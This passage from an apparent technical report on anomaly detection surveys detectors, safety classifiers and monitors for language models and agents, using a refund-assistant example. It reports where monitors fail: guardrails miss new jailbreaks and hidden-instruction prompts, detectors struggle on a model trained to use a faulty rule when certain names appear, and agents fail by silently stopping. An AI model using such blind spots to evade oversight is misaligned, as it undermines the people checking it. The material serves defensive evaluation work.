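Other methods, including averaging over several networks, estimate how uncertain the model is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the model is trained on more normal data and would disappear with unlimited data, although anomalies would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. Combining distance with uncertainty helped some models recognise textures as anomalies, but did not consistently help with other anomalies.

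A generative model seems better suited to the task, because it estimates how probable each input is instead of separating classes. But an input can be improbable without being more likely to come from another source. What matters is the ratio

probability of the input among anomalies / probability of the input among normal cases

and a model of normal cases supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal values that average 0 and anomalies that average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal values gives high scores to values far from 0 in either direction, which yields an AUROC of 0.86. A useless model centred far below 0 gives higher scores to larger values and reaches 0.92, because the anomalies happen to be larger.

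Earlier experiments on images had exposed a related weakness. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reported that several kinds of generative model failed to distinguish their training data from other images by probability. The paper proposed testing whether an input is typical of what the model would generate. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property the operator measures. For instance, the exact centre of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions has a typical average value but a highly untypical distance from the centre.

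Li and colleagues also tested a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. Its training loss, used as an anomaly score, worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for textures. The generator could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, even though it had never trained on them. Autoencoders could fail in the same way, since a network that reconstructs everything well will give anomalies low scores.

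### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

These failures raise the question of whether a better detector could avoid them all. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the best possible performance as it receives more normal data, for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration. They prove that no method can do this when the combinations are unrestricted. Under some conditions, no method can do it even if normal and anomalous cases never overlap.

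For example, suppose the retailer has 1,000 normal refunds between £1 and £500, none of which is exactly £237.41. That amount may be a normal refund that has not occurred yet, or one that only a fault produces. The data fit both possibilities equally well, so whether a detector accepts or flags the amount, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Collecting more normal refunds reduces the number of amounts missing from the data, but never to zero.

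The operator can avoid this only by assuming something about the anomalies. Suppose every faulty refund differs from every possible normal one by more than £50. The detector can then accept any refund within £50 of a reference refund and flag the rest. It catches every fault, and it raises a false alarm only when a normal refund is more than £50 from every reference refund. Dividing the £500 range into ten equal bands shows that, with 1,000 independent reference refunds, the expected false-alarm rate is at most about 0.37%, however the normal amounts are distributed. This detector uses the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 and a threshold of £50.

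Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are sufficient:

| Assumption | Can a detector learn from enough normal data? | Can the operator know in advance how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous cases never overlap | Not in general | No |
| They are at least a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal cases lie in a region of limited size |
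| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and the normal region has no holes or dents | No, with two or more features | No |
| As in the previous row, and the normal cases also have a density | Yes | No |

These guarantees are for the worst case, so a detector may work well on real data without meeting any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real anomalies are often well separated from normal data. But an operator can't confirm this for anomalies nobody has seen, and the separation depends on the features. For example, dogs and cats were not far apart in the features of the network that Li and colleagues trained, though they look different to a person.

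The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of features. If the refund detector used three features with ten bands each, there would be 1,000 combinations instead of ten. If it measured closeness by the largest of the three differences, it would need 100,000 reference cases to keep the same bound on false alarms.

### Detectors for particular kinds of change

Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors. Their theory supports detection when anomalies clearly differ from normal images in both content and style. It therefore helps an operator to know which changes a given detector can find, and several benchmarks from 2026 provide evidence on this.

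Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from two hospital datasets, each with over 1,000 participants. They altered the recordings to mimic accidental errors, such as swapping electrode channels, using the wrong sampling rate or filtering out some frequencies. Scores from a classifier trained to make diagnoses largely failed to detect the changes, while those from a generative model did considerably better, especially for severe changes.

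The first result supports Li and colleagues, but the second shows that their criticism of generative models applies to some changes more than others. This may be because these models are sensitive to low-level patterns in the signal, which a wrong filter or sampling rate alters. Bomatter and Gouk created all the changes artificially, so the results may not carry over to changes such as unfamiliar illnesses.

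De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested whether the best detector on one dataset is also the best on another. They compared seven detectors on 17 sets of normal images, using models that match an image to a list of class names. Every detector missed more than 80% of anomalies on at least one dataset at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the detectors' ranking changed repeatedly with the dataset and the model.

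They explain many of the reversals by what each score ignores. The highest class probability measures how much the best-matching class stands out from the others, but ignores how well the image matches the classes overall. On photographs of bird species, the overall match separated normal images from anomalies almost perfectly, so MaxLogit missed 2% of anomalies while a highest-probability score missed 23%. On ImageNet, how much the best class stood out was more informative, and the ranking reversed.

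De la Jara and colleagues therefore combine three scores: the original detector's score, the overall match, and how much the best match stands out. They convert each into a percentile among normal images and use the most suspicious of the three. When the original detector used the highest-probability score, this reduced the average share of missed anomalies from 42.6% to 30.5%. Using the most suspicious percentile would raise the false-alarm rate if the threshold stayed the same, so they set a new one on a separate group of normal images.

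Other results also show that detection depends on what the anomaly looks like. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) evaluated 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that most performed worse when an artefact did not resemble the part of the image the classifier relied on. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, for example, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks than for black ones. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading methods detect complex anomalies well but do unexpectedly poorly on simple ones, such as digits, textures and sensor noise.

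Within one field, training for detection can still help. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. Further training based on the energy score detected unusual inputs better than using the highest class probability, and it preserved the classifier's accuracy. An operator who expects particular changes, such as a new language or a damaged input field, can choose a detector by testing it on those changes. The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes, because the rankings reversed so easily.

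### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A detector that recognises unusual inputs perfectly may still be poor at finding errors. Suppose it flags exactly the 1,000 Portuguese requests among the assistant's 100,000. If the assistant answers 4% of them wrongly, the same rate as for other requests, the flagged group contains 40 of the day's 4,000 errors, which is as many as flagging 1,000 requests at random would find on average. If the assistant instead gets half the Portuguese requests wrong, the detector finds 500 errors, but these are only about 11% of the total because most errors occur on familiar requests.

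A score that is better at finding unusual inputs can also be worse at finding wrong answers. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores could identify misclassified videos when all the videos came from familiar classes. On Kinetics-600, a dataset of human actions, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for MaxLogit and 0.80 for the energy score. It was also better on two of the other three datasets and roughly equal on the last. In the tests by De la Jara and colleagues, MaxLogit was much better than the highest class probability at separating birds from other images. The two studies used different models and data, so their results do not show how large this trade-off is.

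The difference makes sense because uncertainty between known classes is a good reason to expect a mistake, even though Li and colleagues consider it a poor sign of novelty. Training a model to recognise outliers, known as outlier exposure, may not help detect these mistakes either. Liu and colleagues note that it is ineffective for this task because it narrows the range of the model's confidence on normal cases, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

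Bomatter and Gouk found the same division within a single study, where the classifier's scores largely failed to detect altered brain recordings but predicted where its diagnoses would be wrong. The generative model's scores also predicted errors, and combining the two gave better protection than using either alone.

The retailer can decide how to use its detector by comparing error rates among flagged and unflagged requests. If the detector flags only 1% of requests, people should grade extra flagged outputs, such as 100 of the 500 flagged each day, as they would for any small slice. If half the flagged answers are wrong, the retailer has good reason to send flagged requests to staff. If only about 4% are wrong, the detector may still show that the traffic has changed, but sending flagged requests to staff would add work without catching more errors than sending a random selection.

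## Learned detectors for language models and agents

The detectors in the previous section mostly scored one image, one recording or one set of log fields at a time. Language-model traffic is harder to score because normal use varies so much. An ordinary request might be "shoes too small, refund?" or four paragraphs about a wedding. A detector loose enough to accept this variety will also accept many faults.

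Anomalies are harder to detect in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps and use other software to do so. The sequence of steps an agent takes is called a run, or trajectory. The refund assistant works as an agent when it looks up an order, reads the policy, calculates the refund and pays it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different sequences of actions can complete the same task, so a detector has no single correct sequence to compare a run with. Each step of a failed run may also look ordinary. The assistant might find the right order, quote the right rule, apologise and pass the customer to staff when it could have paid the refund itself.

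False alarms also add up over the steps of a run, as they do over signals and rules. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of normal 20-step runs.

Operators use two main kinds of learned detector. The first is a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples of known failures and looks for similar cases. The second, like the detectors in the previous section, learns only from normal cases and flags whatever differs from them, including new cases that are harmless.

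### Classifiers that learn from known failures

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten of them on 1,445 prompts, of which 510 were harmless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts taken from public datasets to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. Young highlights this drop of 57.2 percentage points. The overall score shows little of it because nine tenths of the prompts were public.

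| Classifier | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

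All nine classifiers for which Young lists both scores did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Their training data may have included some of the public prompts, though Young could not confirm this. Because there are only 145 new prompts, each score on them is uncertain by about eight points.

The drops are not directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were. A classifier that calls almost everything safe therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts as often as before. This seems to have happened with LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 26 points although Young's figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives a fall from about 90% to about a third, so it did get worse at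 detecting harmful prompts. The two classifiers with the smallest drops, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, judged only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly. Their relatively good results on the new prompts may be due more to a tendency to flag everything than to better detection of harmful prompts.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 29 of 600 harmless benchmark prompts (4.8%) and caught 73.6% of 5,761 harmful ones. It caught only 22% of the harmful prompts in Young's comparison, which shows how strongly a detection rate depends on the test.

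The classifier's precision on the benchmark was 99.3%, but over 90% of the benchmark's prompts were harmful. If the refund assistant received ten harmful requests among 100,000, the same error rates would produce about seven true alarms and 4,800 false ones, a precision of 0.15%. The false-alarm rate on live traffic could also be quite different, because customers' questions about shoes are unlike benchmark prompts. The retailer can estimate this rate by running the classifier for a day without acting on its output. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the share flagged is close to the false-alarm rate.

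A safety classifier can be adapted without retraining. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note that safety classifiers apply the policy they learned in training, which may not be the operator's, and that they get worse as traffic changes. Their add-on uses the classifier's internal calculations to estimate the probability that each verdict contradicts the operator's policy, then corrects the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In the best case, it caught 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. It also detected all ten attack campaigns in a test where each campaign used a category of harm absent from the add-on's training.

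### Scoring a model's internal activations

A model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Suppose the refund assistant starts approving refunds whenever a customer claims to work for the retailer. The approvals read like any others, but the calculations that led to them may differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such differences in the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between reading a request and producing its answer. A simple version works as follows:

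1. Collect requests that the model is known to have handled normally, and record its activations at one or more layers of the network.
2. Calculate the average of these activations and how they vary together.
3. Score each new request by the Mahalanobis distance between its activations and that average.
4. Flag the request if the score exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set with the conformal method from the previous section.

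The operator doesn't have to guess what might trigger the abnormal behaviour.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a known abnormality. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested on telling the two groups apart on hard questions with names they had not seen.

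The researchers tried many kinds of feature besides the activations themselves. One was an estimate of how much each part of the network influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Another was how far the answer shifted when they reworded the question. The results varied greatly between tasks and between models:

| Task | Average AUROC of the detectors, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC of the detectors, Llama 3.1 8B |
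|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to activations gave an average score of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The rewording test scored 0.51 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. Some of Llama's low scores came from tasks on which it had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, but it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks.

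In the population task, the correct answer was unintentionally "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, so normal test cases also differed from the reference. This could explain Llama's result, although the detectors still did well on Mistral.

Detection was usually easier when each group had only one name, so the detectors were probably picking up the name itself. They also separated the groups about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 for cases where the rule gave the right answer and 0.79 for cases where the two groups' answers differed. An operator would therefore get alarms about correct answers that the model had reached in an unusual way.

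Running several such detectors together may add little. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of the Mahalanobis distance and another distance measure on the same activations. Detectors based on the influence of each part of the network were less correlated, at 0.60, but a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve detection.

Detectors performed better when they could analyse the unlabelled test cases before scoring them. The best such method averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. However, an operator can do this only after the new behaviour has appeared in the traffic, which is too late to catch the first occurrence. All these methods except the rewording test also require access to the model's internals, which a retailer that rents its model usually lacks.

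### Detectors for whole runs

A simple way to score an agent's run is to turn each step into a list of numbers, average the lists and apply an ordinary anomaly detector. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, found that this works poorly, because one strange step among ten moves the average by only a tenth of its own deviation. The best such detector had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of anomalies caught:

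F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trajectory Guard, the detector that Advani built instead, keeps the steps in order. It compresses the task description and the run into 128 numbers each. It learns to place each run close to its own task and far from other tasks, and to reconstruct the steps from the compressed version. A run scores high if it does not suit the task or if its steps form an unusual sequence. Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs but used artificial anomalies to choose the threshold.

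The test anomalies were also artificial. GPT-5 made them by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as closing the music app in the middle of a request about new songs. On two collections of normal and altered runs, Trajectory Guard reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal runs. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten.

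Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections, one of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and one of 184 failure logs from teams of agents. It caught 86% of the runs and 92% of the logs. Neither collection contained normal runs, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a supervised detector, also on artificial anomalies. They altered one step of a good run and had a language model continue from there, which produced 31,742 faulty runs to set beside the same number of good ones. The faults were of three kinds:

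- the agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action, and the task fails
- the agent completes the task but takes unnecessary steps, which the study calls "locally plausible but globally inefficient"
- the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished

A language model with four billion parameters then learned to classify each run and name the first faulty step. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without this training. The training helped much more with finding the fault: TrajAD identified the exact step and described the error adequately in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the untrained model.

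After training on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web browsing, TrajAD also reached an F1 score of 83% in a field absent from its training data, tasks in which an agent acts in a physical environment. It located 38% of the faults in these tasks, compared with 53% when its training included them. The training data contained all three kinds of fault, so this does not test whether the detector would recognise a new kind.

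### Learning from successful runs

Yeh and colleagues trained a detector, OAT, only on successful agent runs because these are easy to collect. OAT treats the activations from successive steps as points along a path and learns how that path develops in these runs. It then reconstructs the activations at each step of a new run, and the step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual and reconstructed activations. OAT can allow for different routes to the same goal because it takes in each step as it occurs instead of predicting the whole run from the task description.

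OAT does not decide whether a run has failed. It starts with a run that is known to have failed and marks the steps responsible. Yeh and colleagues used 103 successful runs from a benchmark of tool use to train and calibrate it, and 88 failed ones to test it:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
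| Isolation forest | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| OAT with a conformal threshold | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

OAT clearly outperformed GPT-5, which did worse than picking a step at random. OAT's advantage over the isolation forest, which scores each step separately, was small. On 184 failed runs from a different benchmark, OAT's F1 was between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5. OAT took about a second per run, including extracting the activations, while GPT-5 took almost 40 seconds.

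An operator could not simply use OAT's flags as alarms, because its threshold allows it to flag 20% of normal steps. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 89% of normal ten-step runs would have at least one flagged step.

LumiMAS, by contrast, decides whether a run is abnormal. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, designed it for teams of agents that pass work to one another. One autoencoder learns the normal pattern of operational figures, such as running time and the number of tokens. A second learns the normal pattern of the agents' text, and a third combines what the other two have learned. The combined version had these results:

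| Failure | Normal runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| A web page contains malicious instructions | 6% | 94% |
| An agent makes up facts | 12% | 65% |
| The user's request contains malicious instructions | 24% | 84% |
| An agent gives biased answers | 33% | 65% |
| Somebody has planted false documents in the agents' database | 65% | 61% |

The false-alarm rate averaged 26.7%, counting the three versions of the malicious request separately. For the planted documents, the detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. The detector that used only the text did better there, flagging 28% of normal runs and 71% of faulty ones.

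These rates are high partly because Solomon and colleagues chose the thresholds with the best F1 scores on data in which half the runs had failed. When failures are rare, such thresholds produce far more false alarms than an operator could accept. A language model that re-examined the flagged runs reduced the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average.

The detector may also need retraining when the application changes. Solomon and colleagues found that they had to retrain theirs after replacing one of the agents' tools, but usually not after switching to a similar task. If the same holds for the refund assistant, the retailer would have to retrain its detector after replacing the software that looks up orders, but perhaps not after letting the assistant handle exchanges.

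### Whether a detector beats counting steps

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so a detector can appear to recognize failures from a run's content when it is only measuring length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) checks for this by comparing detectors with rules that ignore content.

Their main test used an agent that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run counted as successful if it left the database in the right state. Of 660 runs, only 64 succeeded, and these served as the normal reference. At each step, the detector compared the agent's activations with their averages in successful runs:

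*z* = √(average of ((*h* − *μ*)/*σ*)² over all activations)

Here *h* is an activation, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation in the successful runs. The run's score is the highest *z* among its steps. The AUROC for separating failed from successful runs was as follows:

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
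| Length of the transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Difference from the text of successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Verdict of a language model | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The activations gave the best result overall, but for the airline they were hardly better than counting steps. Their 95% range for all runs (0.71 to 0.86) overlaps that of the step count (0.65 to 0.78). Since a run's score is the highest of its step scores, longer runs have more chances to score high. After Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the AUROC of the activations fell to 0.68.

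The text detector's score depended on which model simulated the customer. It was 0.81 in an earlier set of runs with GPT-4o, but fell to 0.55 with a different model, while the activation-based detector stayed at about 0.8. A retailer therefore can't assume that a text detector tested on simulated customers will work on real ones.

#### Failures in which the agent just stops

Most of the failed runs were omissions, in which the agent stops although it could still have completed the task. An omission looks like ordinary text and tool use and need not involve repetition, so a detector of repeated actions reached only 0.67. The language model judge classified 99% of all runs as failures. A successful run can end with the same polite handover to staff as an omission, and the difference is visible only in the database. When Naagarajan and Streif also removed every run in which a tool had returned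 an error, the AUROC of the activations was 0.62 (range 0.52 to 0.72).

Omissions also distort tests of whether a method can find the faulty step. On three sets of runs with many omissions, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while the method based on activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained a step after which the task was impossible. The rule does well because researchers, by convention, label the other failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On failures with a confirmed faulty step, the rule's accuracy was close to chance.

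Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the accuracy of the best simple rule (always choosing the first, middle or last step) from a method's accuracy. A method that is right 53% of the time scores −35 points if the last-step rule is right 88% of the time. None of the methods they ran on agents' runs showed a reliable gain over the best simple rule, although several published systems did on other data.

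Some of the results above lack the same check. Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with choosing the first step or a random one, but not the last. This hardly matters on their second benchmark, where no such rule is right more than 16% of the time. The omission is more serious for Trajectory Guard. Advani's anomalies are good runs with added steps, so counting steps might have caught some of them. It might also have caught some of the runs with unnecessary steps in the TrajAD data of Liu and colleagues.

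#### Using the scores on a live service

Naagarajan and Streif's detector learns from a reference set of successful runs, which the operator has to identify by their outcomes, for example by checking that the right refund reached the customer. The detector still worked when about 30% of the reference runs were unnoticed failures. However, a reference set from one agent does not work for a different agent, so the retailer would have to collect a new one after changing its model.

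With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms are real if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% if 1% fail. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. If the refund assistant failed on 1% of its 100,000 daily requests, the detector would raise about 630 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first. A retailer with time to review 50 runs a day would review the 50 with the highest scores.

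## Testing a monitor on failures it was not built for

Before relying on a monitor, an operator needs to know which failures it can detect, including kinds its designers did not foresee. Nobody can collect examples of an unforeseen failure, but the operator can get some evidence by planting artificial faults in recorded traffic, by leaving one known type of failure out of the monitor's design and then testing on it, or by replaying past incidents.

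### Planting faults of a chosen size

With planted faults, the operator knows exactly which cases are faulty and by how much:

1. Take recorded traffic from a normal period that played no part in setting the monitor's thresholds.
2. Copy it and alter a chosen share of the cases in a specified way, such as multiplying 0.1% of refunds by ten.
3. Run the monitor on the copy with its live thresholds, and record whether and when it raises an alarm.
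4. Run it on the unaltered traffic too, to count false alarms.
5. Repeat with faults of different kinds, sizes and starting times.

The result is the smallest fault of each kind that the monitor reliably detects. For a simple control chart, the operator can calculate this directly. The chart of the refund assistant's daily escalation rate, with limits at 1.67% and 2.33%, would perform as follows if the daily rates are independent and normally distributed:

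| Planted fault | Chance of an alarm on the first day | Chance within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 extra escalations a day | 12% | 60% |
| 330 | 50% | 99% |
| 500 | 94% | Almost 100% |

It helps to test a monitor on several kinds of planted fault. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes eight for a monitor of financial risk data, including a value that stops updating, a wrong sign, a wrong scale and a slow drift. All eight are added to data from after the training period, so they cannot influence the thresholds.

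Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, introduced drift into a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table had no outcome column, so they created one by labeling each row based on a measure of visual similarity. From a certain point on, they based some of the labels on textual similarity instead. They compared a fixed reference sample with each of 50 successive stretches of about 2.75 million rows.

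When the drift changed between 5.2% and 10.3% of all labels, the best of five tests flagged 80.4% of the affected stretches and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When the drift changed between 0.29% and 0.57% of all labels, that test flagged none of the affected stretches. These percentages of changed labels are averages over the whole table. By the study's formula, the weaker drift changed about 1.4% of the labels in the stretches where it was fully active.

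This weak drift went undetected even with millions of rows, probably in part because the threshold had to allow for ordinary variation. One stretch without any planted drift scored about 20 times the usual value, apparently because of daily traffic patterns, and it largely determined the threshold. Another test, which compared the columns one at a time, flagged every stretch, with or without planted drift, so it would have looked perfect if it had been run only on the altered data.

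The operator also has to decide which cases count as faulty after planting a fault. Madabhushi, Kurup and colleagues (2026), in *From Load Tests to Live Streams*, tested a monitor of the traffic between the services that run Amazon's Prime Video. They increased the traffic on some links along a path through five services and labelled the services at both ends of each altered link as faulty. The monitor's alarms were correct 96% of the time, but it caught only 58% of the labelled services. Madabhushi and colleagues attribute the low figure to their labelling, because they had assumed that the disturbance always reached both services.

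An artificial fault can also be easier to detect than a real one. For example, when researchers inserted wrong steps into the agent runs, the runs became longer.

Some engineers plant faults in live systems. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) traces the idea to a 1975 proposal to insert fake "ghost planes" into an air traffic control system, and describes Chaos Monkey, a program that crashes production servers at random. Sending invalid records through a live hard rule, as suggested earlier, is a small version of this. Unlike a test on recorded traffic, a live test shows whether the logging works and whether the alarm reaches anyone.

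### Leaving one type of failure out

Suppose the retailer has examples of four types of failure: invented policies, wrong amounts, replies in the wrong language and wrongful refusals. It can test how its monitor handles an unfamiliar type as follows:

1. Set aside every example of one type, such as wrong amounts.
2. Use only the other three to train the monitor, select its features and rules, and choose its threshold.
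3. Make no further changes, and run the monitor on the type set aside.
4. Start again from the beginning for each of the other types.

The second step matters even for a detector that trains only on normal cases. If someone tunes it by how many wrong amounts it catches, wrong amounts are no longer an unfamiliar type. *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients* (2024) therefore withheld five classes of unusual astronomical event from the model until the final evaluation. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) includes a stricter version, in which a detector receives examples of only one class of anomaly and the anomalies in the test all come from other classes.

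Holding back a random share of the examples is not enough to test a monitor on failures it was not built for. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's activations, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

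One possible reason for the drop is that the classifier had learned to recognise the datasets. Many of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing a prompt's source often revealed its label. A separate classifier could identify the source with 96.6% accuracy. However, removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the results, so Fomin does not claim that such features caused the drop.

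Leaving out a dataset is a milder test than leaving out a type of attack, because the remaining datasets may still contain attacks of that type. Detection rates still varied widely. The classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 91% of the harmful requests in one unseen dataset (AdvBench) and 43% of those in another (HarmBench). It also caught 99% of a set of attacks on agents, whereas the classifier based on a small Qwen model caught none.

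### Reporting each type at the live threshold

For each type, the operator should report the share of failures caught at the false-alarm rate the monitor will have in live use. An average AUROC can hide poor performance at that rate because it covers every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. The refund assistant's staff can handle a rate of only 0.04%, and performance up to that rate contributes at most 0.0004 to the AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at 0.04% and everything at any higher rate would be useless to the retailer but have an AUROC of 0.9996.

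Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, conclude that measures emphasising low false-alarm rates suit practitioners better. They report that antivirus software, for example, needs a rate of about 1 in 10,000 or lower. For strong classifiers, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. This whole range is above the 0.04% that the retailer can tolerate.

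A score that combines all types of anomaly can hide a detector's failure to find some of them. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in the real accounts of four companies, including extreme amounts, unused accounts and unusual pairs of accounts. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their 100 highest-ranked entries. But at least 95.8 of those 98 were entries on an account that had never been used before, so an auditor who reviewed the list would have seen almost none of the other four types.

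Gronewald and colleagues therefore divide the review budget among the types and give no credit for hits beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five types that each have plenty of cases, the share is 20, and the score is

the average over the five types of min(hits of that type, 20)/20

A list with 98 hits, all of one type, scores only 0.2. The three detectors scored at most 0.226, based on hits averaged over five runs. A nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies but scored at least 0.284, because its hits covered more than one type.

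They also report how far down the list each type first appears. In a separate synthetic ledger, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries, but the first payment linked to an unrelated transaction appeared at position 4,641 in its ranking. Even a model trained on labelled examples ranked none of these payments in its first 1,000 entries. Ranking by a simple count of the differences between each payment and the entry it referred to put all 20 in the first 1,000. The other models had scored each line separately, so their scores did not reflect the relation between the two entries.

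Feedback from reviewers did little to help the detector find more types of anomaly. In the same synthetic ledger, a detector that learned from each batch of 25 reviews found 68 anomalies per 100 reviews instead of 40, but the average number of anomaly types it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

Fomin also reports results by type, along with the share of harmless prompts each classifier flagged:

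| Type of prompt | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | New classifier, on datasets left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Attempts to bypass safety training | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents or other data | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

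LlamaGuard is the best of the three at detecting harmful requests and the worst at everything else. All three false-alarm rates are too high for the refund assistant, so the retailer would have to choose much stricter thresholds and measure the detection rates again. The ranking might then change.

The number of test cases for each type matters too. A monitor that catches all ten examples of a type could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

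### Why held-out types reveal little about new ones

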